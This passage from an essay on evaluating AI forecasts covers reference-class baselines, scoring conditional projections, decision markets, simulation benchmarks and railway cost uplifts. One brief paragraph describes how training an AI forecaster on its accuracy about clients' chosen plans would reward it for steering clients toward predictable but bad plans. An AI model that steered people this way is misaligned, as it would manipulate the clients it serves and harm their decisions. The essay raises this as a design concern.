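Each starting year in the table can be defended. Counting from 1945 uses the most data but includes the 25 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Counting from 2007 reflects recent conditions but starts just after the last event, which guarantees a count of zero. Starting one year earlier includes North Korea's test and raises the baseline from 18% to 44%.

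Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that an event can be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. He argues that all the main interpretations of probability have versions of the problem, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, and not just the frequency interpretation, as is usually thought. An AI developer therefore can't avoid the problem by calling the 12% its system's degree of belief.

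Ideally, the evaluator would use a reference class in which the event is equally frequent in every part. But *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that, with finite data and computation, nobody can find such a class or even confirm that a given class meets this standard.

One practical answer is to average over several reasonable classes. The three baselines in the table average 41%. Under the Brier score, this has a guaranteed benefit:

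Score of the average forecast = average of the separate scores − variance of the forecasts

The variance is never negative, so the average forecast always does at least as well as a class picked at random would on average. If no country tests by 2036, the three baselines will score 0.20 on average and the 41% forecast will score 0.17. If one does, the figures will be 0.38 and 0.34. The best single class may do better, but the evaluator doesn't know in advance which one that is. Averaging these three gives the years since 2007 extra weight, because all three classes include them.

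Reference classes can also differ in kind. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, suggests that a would-be start-up founder should look at the success rates of start-ups, all new businesses and companies founded by friends. The founder would also consider their own record in other things and estimate the chance of completing each step towards success. For the nuclear question, an evaluator could similarly find what share of the countries that began a weapons programme went on to test a weapon.

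An evaluator can also check the baseline rule by applying it to the past. At the end of 1966, the formula with all years since 1945 would have given an 87% chance that a new country would test a nuclear weapon within ten years, and India did. Repeating this every ten years through 2016 gives six forecasts, with an average Brier score of 0.39. Using only the latest 20 years each time gives 0.38. Both scores are much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

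The formula did badly because it was slow to adjust to a falling rate. Five countries began testing in the first 20 years and only three in the next 62. Six outcomes are far too few to rank these rules reliably, but they are a good reason not to dismiss the system's forecast just for being far below 62%.

It is best to choose the reference classes before seeing the system's answer, so that nobody can pick one because it makes the answer look good.

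### How hard baselines are to beat

Simple baselines have outperformed many experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions on subjects such as inflation, elections and war from about 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists and intelligence analysts. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Experts who drew on many kinds of information and were less sure of themselves sometimes beat the simple rules, but not by much, and formal statistical models beat even these experts.

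*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the 2005 book on the study, mentions the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock was too hard on the experts because he asked them difficult questions. Easier questions would probably have increased the experts' lead over random guessing, but would have helped them much less against extrapolation, which is also accurate on easy questions.

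The experts didn't seem to have an advantage at longer horizons either. Tetlock said in a master class published by Edge (2015) that on questions about five years ahead, people who beat random guessing still did no better than simple extrapolation.

How hard a baseline is to beat depends on the questions. The forecasting company Hypermind (2026) tested a no-change rule on the yes-or-no questions in its own prediction markets. The rule did worse than chance, while the markets' prices had about half the error of chance. Hypermind concludes that its questions tend to be about matters in real doubt. Beating the no-change rule on questions like these is therefore little evidence of a system's skill, though it would be stronger evidence on routine questions, where the status quo usually holds.

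AI systems may also do well because they are good at working out baselines themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that language models may have an advantage on ForecastBench's dataset questions, which involve looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates. It considers market questions a better test in some ways, since they often require judgment about new, one-off events.

On those market questions, forecasters also see a market price, which is a strong baseline. *The copier line* found that none of the 527 forecasters demonstrably beat it, and that 442 were significantly worse even after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest to beating it were Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median forecast, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. The article argues that the uncorrected figures are fair for these two because other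 people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable, but it still leaves only two of the 527 as candidates for having beaten the market price.

This test was a little harsher than it sounds, because the price used for scoring came from the day the forecasts were due, ten days after the price in the question. The article also gives an estimated score for submitting the older price unchanged, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than that.

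ForecastBench runs its own set of models on identical questions with and without the price, which shows how much they depend on it. On the benchmark's index, higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. On average, then, departing from the price made their forecasts less accurate. These are the benchmark's standard models rather than the best forecasting systems, but the result shows why an evaluator should know what information a system had before praising its score.

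A forecast that does worse than a baseline can still contain useful information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the market consensus on a set of questions from heavily traded prediction markets. Combining the system's forecasts with the consensus beat the consensus alone, so the forecasts must have contained some information that the market prices lacked. An evaluator can apply the same test to any baseline by checking whether a mixture of the forecast and the baseline beats the baseline alone.

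About half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already considered their outcomes nearly certain. The average forecaster did best relative to the market on questions where the price indicated the most uncertainty. AI systems' poor results against these prices therefore don't imply that they would do as badly against a ten-year market price, which is a much weaker baseline.

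### When the past is a poor guide

A rule can have an excellent record and still be dangerous to rely on. The essay on forecasting hurdles describes a world where a pandemic or similar catastrophe has a 2% chance of occurring each year. On average, it takes 50 years for one to occur. Until one does, a forecaster who always says 0% has a better record than one who correctly says 2%.

The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for ruling out a rare catastrophe, even when the catastrophe happens. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives a pandemic a 2% chance each year and another gives it 0%. After 49 years without a pandemic and one year with one, their yearly scores add up to 0.98 and 1.00, where lower is better. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite penalty. For rare disasters, a no-change baseline should therefore include a small probability of change,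 and a few quiet years shouldn't count as evidence that predicting no change is the best rule.

Baselines also fail when the pace of change shifts, as it has with recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions by several groups, including Todd's own, with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and mostly only the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

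Some forecasts were far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by December 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

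Todd also predicted that AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd attributes such errors partly to not knowing which trend to extend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued.

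Another mistake was to think in percentage points. Todd now regards a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. Scores can't keep doubling, since they can't exceed 100%, so an evaluator might extend the log odds in a straight line instead.

Even then, the forecast depends heavily on where the trend line starts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists a starting FrontierMath score of 2%, or 24% if OpenAI's o3 model is included, and a score of 40.7% at the end of 2025. A straight line in log odds from 24% to 40.7%, extended by nine months, gives about 55% for September 2026. Starting the line at 2% gives about 91%, close to the actual 94%. The two starting points differ only in whether one model is included, so choosing where a trend starts raises the same problem as choosing a reference class for a frequency. Justifying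 the choice of the more accurate line would have been much harder before the result was known.

Epoch AI's results also help balance Todd's. The median forecast in its survey for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The median forecasts were fairly close on most other benchmarks, though they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. A forecast of no change on FrontierMath would have been at least 16 points too low. Over that one year, people who expected rapid progress mostly did well.

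A baseline of no change worked well for some other questions about AI in the period Todd reviewed. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. An earlier analysis by a researcher at Open Philanthropy found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Adding the same upward correction to every AI forecast would have made the overestimates worse, so an evaluator needs a baseline for the specific quantity being forecast.

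The nuclear baseline could become unreliable in a similar way if the United States and Russia carry out their threats to resume testing, because past frequencies give little idea of what other countries would then do. One country tested for the first time between 1970 and 1992, while the United States was still testing regularly, and two more have done so in the 34 years since. These numbers are too small to show whether American tests make first tests by other countries more or less likely, so an evaluator would have to examine the system's reasons for expecting either.

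## Scoring projections that depend on stated assumptions

If American tests might lead other countries to test, the foreign ministry could ask the imaginary system a narrower question. If the United States tests a nuclear weapon by the end of 2028, how likely is a new country to test by the end of 2036? Suppose the system answers 20%. That answer applies only if the United States does test, just as the projection of 0.30 °C of warming applies only if the heating effect of greenhouse gases rises by 0.5 watts per square metre. If the condition isn't met, an evaluator can either void the forecast or rerun it with what actually happened.

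### Voiding and rerunning

Under the first method, the 20% gets no score if the United States hasn't tested by the end of 2028. If it has, the evaluator uses the Brier score as usual. Suppose the condition has probability c, and the event has probability q if the condition holds. The expected score for a forecast f is then

c × [(f − q)² + q(1 − q)]

This is still lowest at f = q, so honest forecasting is still the best strategy. The result holds only if c is above zero and the forecast does not affect whether the condition is met.

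Voiding wastes most of the questions when their conditions are unlikely. Telling two fairly different forecasters apart takes about 200 scored questions, so if each condition had a 10% chance, the evaluator would have to ask about 2,000. Voiding also works badly when the condition is a quantity. The heating effect will almost certainly not rise by exactly 0.5 watts, so the evaluator has to set a range in advance, such as 0.45 to 0.55. If the actual rise is 0.4, the evaluator has to void the question after waiting ten years.

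Rerunning avoids this. The system's projection implies a ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6 °C for each extra watt per square metre. Suppose the heating effect rises by 0.4 watts and the world warms by 0.24 °C. The raw projection was 0.06 °C too high, but 0.6 × 0.4 is exactly 0.24. The system had the ratio right, and the whole error came from the assumed input. Here is that case with two others:

| Actual rise (watts) | Actual warming | Error of raw projection | Rerun projection | Error after rerun |
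|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24 °C | +0.06 | 0.24 °C | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 °C | −0.15 | 0.48 °C | +0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 °C | 0 | 0.24 °C | −0.06 |

In the last row, the raw projection looks perfect only because two errors cancelled out. The heating effect rose less than assumed, and each watt of it caused more warming than predicted.

A projection can be rerun in 2036 only if someone can still apply the rule that produced it. A climate model is a program, so its owners can run it again. An AI system that answers in a sentence may have no fixed rule, and its successor's training data will already show how much the world has warmed. The evaluator should therefore ask in 2026 for projections at several inputs, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 watts, and store them all.

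### What happened to past climate projections

Climate scientists have applied this correction to real projections. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), compared 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, with observations up to the end of 2017. They first compared the raw warming trends. They then compared the warming per unit of heating effect, expressed as the warming that would accompany a doubling of carbon dioxide:

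Implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in human-caused heating effect)

Doubling carbon dioxide has a heating effect of 3.7 watts per square metre, so the imaginary system's ratio of 0.6 corresponds to about 2.2 °C of warming per doubling. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed values included zero.

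Ten of the 17 raw projections were consistent with observations, and 14 were after the correction. Five of the seven that had failed now passed, but one from 1970 that had passed now failed. Several models from the 1970s had offsetting errors, as in the last row of the table but with the signs reversed. They left out the ocean's slow uptake of heat, which made their ratios somewhat too high, and every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their inputs somewhat too low, so their temperature projections came out about right.

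The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen's team, which featured prominently in testimony to Congress. Its middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%, but the heating effect used as an input also grew 27% faster than the best estimate of the actual increase. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves a ratio of warming to heating that is roughly 21% too high, so the wrong input explains about half of the error. The remainder is within the margin of uncertainty. Some of it may also come from comparing modeled air temperatures with records that use sea surface temperatures over the ocean, which tends to make the models look about 7% too warm.

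The projections' average skill score, measured against a baseline of no warming, was 0.69 both with and without the correction. Hansen's middle scenario rose from 0.48 to 0.79, while the 1970 projection that failed after the correction fell from 0.91 to 0.41. The increase from 10 to 14 consistent projections may also be partly due to extra uncertainty. Nobody can measure the past heating effect exactly, so Hausfather and colleagues used 1,000 estimates of it, and a wider margin of error makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent.

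A simple ratio also fails when the actual input follows a very different path from the assumed one. Another of Hansen's scenarios, in which the heating effect levelled off after 2000, failed the corrected test, although the same model passed in the other two. The oceans take decades to warm, so temperatures keep rising after the heating effect stops growing, which inflates the ratio. In most of the projections, the heating effect grew at a rate within a factor of 1.3 of the best estimate. The imaginary system's 0.5 watts is within that factor of 0.4 but not of 0.8, so the table's second row deserves less trust than the first.

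Ten years is also a short time for this kind of test. Hausfather and colleagues left a 2007 projection out of their main analysis because a decade of data was too uncertain to support many conclusions. The imaginary projection also covers a decade, so even in 2036 the result would be weak evidence about whether 0.6 was right. An evaluator could learn more in 2026 by comparing the ratio with the past 50 years of observations, though the system may have learned the ratio from those observations.

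### Is a projection a prediction?

When a projection misses, its makers often reply that they never predicted anything. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) makes this argument about its yearly projections of American energy use. According to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), projections of total energy use since 1994 had missed by 9.2% on average and were too high in 81% of comparisons. Projections of coal-fired electricity had missed by 48.8% and were too high in 97.8%. Those for wind and solar power were usually too low. (Successive editions cover many of the same years, so one surprise can produce dozens of misses in the same direction.)

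EIA replies that its projections are "not statements of what will happen" but of what would happen under its assumptions. Its main projection assumes that laws stay the same and that temporary tax credits expire on schedule, but Congress repeatedly extended the credits for wind and solar power. This defence is reasonable, and it can be tested by rerunning the model with the actual credits. If the extensions explain the error, the rerun should produce roughly the right amount of wind and solar power. The retrospectives don't test this because they compare only the original figures with what happened.

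The defence is weaker for natural gas. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes much of that miss to unexpectedly large improvements in shale drilling from about 2008. In some years, production exceeded even a high-supply projection that assumed faster development. If EIA could excuse errors by calling every input an assumption, including the pace of technical progress, no result could count against the model.

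The wording of the disclaimer also affects whether a projection can be tested. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, which covers editions up to 2008, describes the projections as what "might happen". The 2022 edition uses "would happen" and the 2026 edition "could happen". A rerun can refute only the "would" version, because almost any result is consistent with "might" or "could".

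People who plan power stations still need to know what will happen, and an assumption that has failed repeatedly in one direction will probably fail that way again. (Official budget baselines, which often assume unchanged laws, cause similar disputes.) The evaluator can ask the AI system to forecast the condition as well. If it thinks rises of 0.4 and 0.8 watts are equally likely, its average forecast for warming is 0.6 watts × 0.6 °C per watt, or 0.36 °C. The evaluator can score that figure whatever the heating effect turns out to be, and score the ratio separately.

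### Conditional forecasts and causal claims

Suppose the system gives a 20% chance of a new country testing if the United States tests, and 11% if it doesn't. The difference may arise only because a collapse in relations between the great powers would make both events more likely. In that case, the ministry would be wrong to conclude that an American test would nearly double the risk, and persuading the United States not to test might not reduce it.

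Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, illustrate the problem with mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when an outbreak is severe. A forecaster may therefore expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even while believing that mandates save lives. Some invented numbers show how this happens:

| Outbreak | Chance | Chance of a mandate | Deaths with a mandate | Deaths without one |
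|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 80,000 | 100,000 |

A mandate prevents a fifth of the deaths in either kind of outbreak. But 80% of mandates occur in severe outbreaks, so average deaths are 336,000 with a mandate and only 180,000 without one. A forecaster gets the best expected score by giving exactly these two figures. A government that took the difference as the effect of the policy would conclude that mandates cause 156,000 deaths, when imposing one in every outbreak would prevent 60,000 on average. A forecaster can therefore have a perfect record on conditional questions without knowing what a policy would do.

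FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused event doing more than $1 billion of damage. The model answered 62% if the United States passed a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, probably after a major shock that might itself involve the damage. FutureSearch considers the answer well reasoned but thinks it addresses the wrong question.

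Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately, with everything else equal in the short run, so that forecasters don't have to imagine what led to it. If they were asked about a mandate in a year's time, they would have to guess what the outbreak will look like by then. Better wording doesn't make the answers easier to score, because nobody will see the same outbreak both with and without a mandate. In their own study of pandemic policies, the researchers scored forecasters against one another instead.

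FutureSearch sells forecasts based on a similar idea. It tells its AI to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision, and to forecast the outcome of each option. It recommends this method only when one person is deciding soon, supplies the relevant background and can't easily reverse the decision, as when a foundation awards a grant. Its evidence that the method works comes from reading the AI's reasoning rather than from scoring the forecasts against outcomes.

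Another approach is to ask separately about each set of circumstances. In the mask example, separate questions about severe and mild outbreaks would show the benefit of a mandate in both. Alexander points out that an AI could do this for all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no circumstances, far too many to ask people about. But Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, warns that the list has to include everything that affects both the policy and the outcome, and nothing that the policy affects. That is usually hard and sometimes impossible. Only one of the 1,024 combinations will occur, so the evaluator could score very few of the answers.

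### Why decision markets have the same problem

A decision market uses conditional forecasts to make choices. Traders bet on how well each option would turn out, the organizer picks the option with the best price, and everyone who bet on the others gets their money back. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government based on this idea, called futarchy. As Dynomight argues, the prices are conditional probabilities, so they reflect the circumstances that lead to each choice as well as its effects.

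Choosing by price also breaks the rule that a forecast must not influence its own condition. Suppose a transport department will build whichever of two railway routes has the higher price for finishing on budget. The northern route is at 60% and the southern at 50%. A trader knows that the northern price is right but that the southern route's true chance is only 20%. Correcting only the southern price would earn the trader nothing, because the department would build the northern route and refund the southern bets. But if the trader also pushes the northern price down to 10%, and no other traders intervene, the department will build the southern route, which is the worse one. The trader can then expect to profit from the bets against the southern route, and will get a refund on the northern bets.

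Some randomness removes this incentive. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a theorem by Chen and colleagues that a decision market that chooses by its prices is strictly proper if and only if it chooses at random and gives every option some chance. Suppose the department builds the higher-priced route 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. It divides each payment by the chance of building that route, so payments on the less likely route are multiplied by 20. The trader's expected payment for each route then doesn't depend on which one the department favours. If payments equal the improvement in Brier score, honestly correcting the southern price earns (0.5 − 0.2)², or 0.09, on average. Falsely lowering the northern price costs (0.6 − 0.1)², or 0.25, so doing both loses money on average.

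Randomizing also solves the mask problem, because a mandate chosen at random doesn't depend on how severe the outbreak is. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices conditional on random decisions would be sound. But the organizer must then sometimes choose an option that the forecasts suggest is worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the organizer decides freely, with the option of using the prices. On 20, the bets stand and a coin flip decides. With two options, this procedure forces the worse one 2.5% of the time. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* proposes running 1,000 markets and letting the bets stand in only one, chosen at random, so that traders could use the same money in all of them.

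People disagree about how much the flaw matters in practice. A user of Manifold, a prediction market site, set up a market on which of two coins to flip. Before the choice, traders would learn how one of the coins was biased, so bets on that coin would probably stand only if the news was good. The coin's price rose to 90%, as Dynomight had predicted. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* objects that real decisions rarely involve such exact odds or such a convenient revelation. It also describes a market that chose moves in rock-paper-scissors and won 4–3, but a player choosing at random would win such a match half the time.

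A department could choose at random which of a hundred small road repairs to carry out, but it could hardly decide at random whether to build a £2.0 billion railway, and no government should decide that way whether to conduct a nuclear test. Randomizing also doesn't shorten the wait for a long project's results.

The same incentive can arise without a market. Suppose a developer trains an AI system to accurately forecast the outcome of whichever plan a client adopts. The best expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 for a plan with a 60% chance of success and 0 for a plan that is certain to fail. The training would reward the system for steering clients towards plans with predictable outcomes, even bad ones.

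### How well AI systems answer conditional questions

Evidence on how well AI systems make conditional forecasts is scarce. By June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had run an evaluation in which AI systems did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It was not widely known. In *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable*, from that month, a researcher who had studied forecast accuracy for years knew of no such evaluation. Alexander, who spoke to people at the Institute, reports that the systems seemed not to fully understand the idea of a conditional. The experts thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions but expected gradual improvement. They hoped to have better measurements within a few months.

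The institute's published results come from simulations, where it can observe what would have happened otherwise. Its main simulation is Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, published in June, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave AI models a report on a game at turn 60. They then copied the saved game, changed one thing and continued the game. In one version they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury.

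All nine models in the main comparison forecast the altered games better when told about the change, by between 0.013 and 0.062. The researchers also gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, an "if" clause that changed nothing, and its Brier score hardly moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real change of government it worsened to 0.360, so the model was reacting to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if", though not necessarily correctly. The researchers describe these tests as demonstrations, too small to measure the skill properly.

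A larger study with the same title followed in November. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) played eight Freeciv games forward from turn 60, 1,000 times each, with different random events. This gave them a close estimate of the true probability of each outcome. They asked 24 models for a forecast, revealed one fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again.

When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. Only seven of the 24 models improved overall. Much of the loss of accuracy came from questions about the same quantity as the fact. On the other questions, the average model improved slightly.

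No model beat a baseline that ignored the revealed fact and used average frequencies from the other games. The models' average squared error against the true probability was 0.119, equivalent to missing by about 34 percentage points, while the baseline's was 0.064, or about 25 points. Someone who knew the true probability before the fact was revealed, and then ignored the fact, would have missed by only about 12 points. Most of the models' error therefore came from misjudging the game even before the fact was revealed. They also did worse than the baseline on ordinary questions about Freeciv.

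The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the baseline used other games that the models never saw, and because the researchers requested the lowest reasoning setting where they could. The questions tested only correlation, since the researchers revealed facts that had arisen naturally rather than changing the game.

For causal questions, the November study used a simulated epidemic. The models read a report on the first 20 days and forecast infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of people were vaccinated on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. This task was easier than most policy questions because the report included the disease's parameters and the prompt included the vaccine's effectiveness. Even so, when there was no vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat a forecast calculated from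 standard epidemic equations and the same report.

Other researchers use simulators for the same reason. As *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) notes, real data seldom include the outcome under conditions that someone chose. But a simulation has fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at Freeciv may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents. Alexander argues for using Freeciv anyway, because the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in the real world, even if the real world is harder to forecast. Nobody has yet tested whether the gaps are similar.

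If real questions show the same pattern, an evaluator should worry more about the size of an AI's conditional claims than their direction. Any competent system will predict more warming from a stronger heating effect. The climate office needs to check whether the figure is 0.6 or 0.9 °C per watt.

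## Correcting an AI's plan by the record of similar projects

The transport department can correct the cost estimate in its railway plan using records of several hundred finished railways, which show what planners expected to spend and what the lines actually cost. This method is called reference class forecasting. If railways usually cost more than planned, the imaginary system's £2.0 billion is probably too low, and the department can adjust it on the day the plan arrives. The department can't rerun its plan with actual figures, as the climate office can rerun its projection in 2036 with the actual heating effect, because no formula turns a route and a design into a final cost.

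### The outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in 1979. They argued that people underestimate the cost and duration of their plans largely because they neglect how similar plans turned out. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's experience on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same point. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

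The expert's first estimate used what Kahneman calls the inside view, which means imagining the steps of this particular project and adding them up. The second used the outside view, which means ignoring the steps and looking at what happened to similar projects. The expert already knew the relevant facts when making the first estimate but hadn't thought to use them. An AI system could easily make the same mistake. It was probably trained on many accounts of cost overruns, but it may not use them when someone asks for a railway plan.

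Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the idea into a procedure:

1. Choose a reference class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Work out the distribution of their overruns.
3. Place the new project in that distribution and adjust its estimate accordingly.

The first step has the same reference class problem as the nuclear baseline. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) suggests that 20 to 30 similar projects are enough for useful results. It found no statistical reason to separate bridges from tunnels, or British railways from foreign ones.

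### Reading an uplift from past overruns

An overrun compares a project's final cost with its estimate, after removing general inflation:

Overrun = (final cost ÷ estimated cost) − 1

Suppose a class contains ten finished projects with overruns of −10%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 18%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 200%. If the planners had added 45% to every estimate, eight of the ten would have stayed within budget. The uplift for 80% certainty is therefore 45%. Five of the ten would have stayed within budget with an extra 18%, so that is the uplift for even odds. In general,

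Corrected estimate = original estimate × (1 + uplift)

where the uplift for certainty p is the smallest percentage that would have been enough for a share p of the class.

The right level of certainty depends on what happens if the money runs out. Flyvbjerg recommends 80% to 90% for a stand-alone project with no access to further funds. The Department for Transport has typically been willing to accept a 20% risk of overrun on large local schemes, which means using the uplift for 80% certainty. These levels are easy to mix up. Flyvbjerg's own example of a £300 million metro is supposed to use the 57% uplift for 80% certainty, but its budget of £504 million includes the 68% uplift for 90% certainty.

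### Correcting the £2.0 billion railway

The British government adopted the method in 2004, with a class of 46 railways, three of them British. The 2020 update has 355 railways, 18 of them British. The table shows the imaginary plan with each set of uplifts applied. A strategic outline case is an early argument for doing something, an outline case develops the options, and a full business case supports the final decision to build.

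| Uplifts used | Even odds | 80% certainty | Cost at even odds | Cost at 80% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, full business case | 40% | 57% | £2.80bn | £3.14bn |
| 2020, full business case | 19% | 60% | £2.38bn | £3.20bn |
| 2020, outline case | 19% | 77% | £2.38bn | £3.54bn |
| 2020, strategic outline case | 19% | 121% | £2.38bn | £4.42bn |

The larger class halved the uplift at even odds but barely changed it at 80%. For the same railway, the 2004 table gives a cost £420 million higher at even odds than the newer one. An evaluator should therefore record which table they used and keep to it. The newer class is ageing too, since its cost data end in 2011. The department has reissued its guidance, *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs*, since May 2024, and a real appraisal should follow the current version.

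The typical overrun is the same at all three stages, but the worst overruns are much larger for early estimates. The department's consultants suggest that planners tend to stick to their first figure and that only a minority of projects change greatly in scope. The early-stage uplifts deserve some caution because the adjustment for stage presumably comes from pooled data rather than from railways alone. For roads, bridges and tunnels, and buildings, the 80% uplift rises by exactly the same amounts as for railways, 17 percentage points at the outline stage and 61 at the strategic stage.

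The evaluator should choose the row for an AI's plan by the investigation behind the estimate. The system could produce hundreds of pages in an afternoon, with every bridge priced, and the result might look like a full business case. But if nobody has drilled into the ground or negotiated with landowners, the plan has the uncertainties of a much earlier stage. Using the row for that stage could give £4.42 billion instead of £3.20 billion.

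The uplifts also apply only to a base cost, meaning an estimate with no allowance for risk. Planners often add a 10% contingency. If the system's £2.0 billion estimate already includes that, the base cost is £1.82 billion and the corrected figure for 80% certainty at the full business case is £2.91 billion.

The department can use the same distribution to check the probabilities that the system gives for the cost. The system earlier gave a 60% chance that the line would cost less than £2.2 billion, which means an overrun of less than 10%. In the department's class, about seven railways in ten overran, and half overran by more than 19%, so between 30% and 50% overran by less than 10% or not at all. The system's 60% is more optimistic than this record, and the department can ask why before spending any money.

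An evaluator who corrects only the cost of a plan could approve a railway that isn't worth building. The railways in the class typically took 20% longer to build than planned and attracted 30% fewer passengers. Suppose the system predicts benefits worth £3.0 billion, or £1.50 for every pound spent. If benefits fall in line with passenger numbers, the typical corrections reduce them to £2.1 billion and raise the cost to £2.38 billion, so each pound spent returns 88p. The passenger figures come from the first few years after opening, so they may understate the eventual use of lines that fill up slowly.

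### Why the average overrun misleads

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, collected estimates and results for 2,062 public investments in 104 countries. Railways overran by 40% on average. Adding 40% to the estimate for every new railway could mislead, because an average is a poor guide to a typical project when a few projects overrun enormously.

In the invented class of ten projects, the average overrun is 38%, but seven of the ten had smaller overruns. One project's 200% overrun makes up more than half of the total. If that overrun had been 1,000%, the average would have been 118%, but the uplifts for even odds and for 80% certainty would not have changed.

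Real projects have more extreme overruns than a bell curve would predict. Kurtosis, which measures the weight of extreme cases, is 3 for a bell curve, but Flyvbjerg and Bester found a kurtosis of 724 for cost overruns. In the Department for Transport's data on 5,303 computing projects, the median overrun was zero, but the average was 42%, even excluding the top and bottom 5%.

A small class of similar projects can easily miss the rare disasters. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) found that 6% of 63 light-rail lines had overruns of at least 143%. A random class of 20 such lines would have a 29% chance (0.94^20) of including none with an overrun that large, and its average overrun would then be too low.

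The average overrun is still the right figure for an investor budgeting for many projects. Flyvbjerg recommends the even-odds uplift for such an investor, because savings on some projects can pay for overruns on others, but the savings are smaller than the overruns. A department that budgets for ten £2.0 billion railways with the even-odds uplift of 19% will set aside £23.8 billion. It should expect to spend £26.0 billion, because the average overrun in the railways' class is 30%. That average leaves out the most extreme projects, so the real shortfall is probably larger than £2.2 billion.

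No department can afford to budget every project for the worst case. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, discuss Flyvbjerg's more recent advice to "cut off" the extreme end of the distribution by finding the most likely causes of disaster and dealing with them in advance. They object that nobody knows how much each precaution should reduce the uplift.

### Evidence that the correction works

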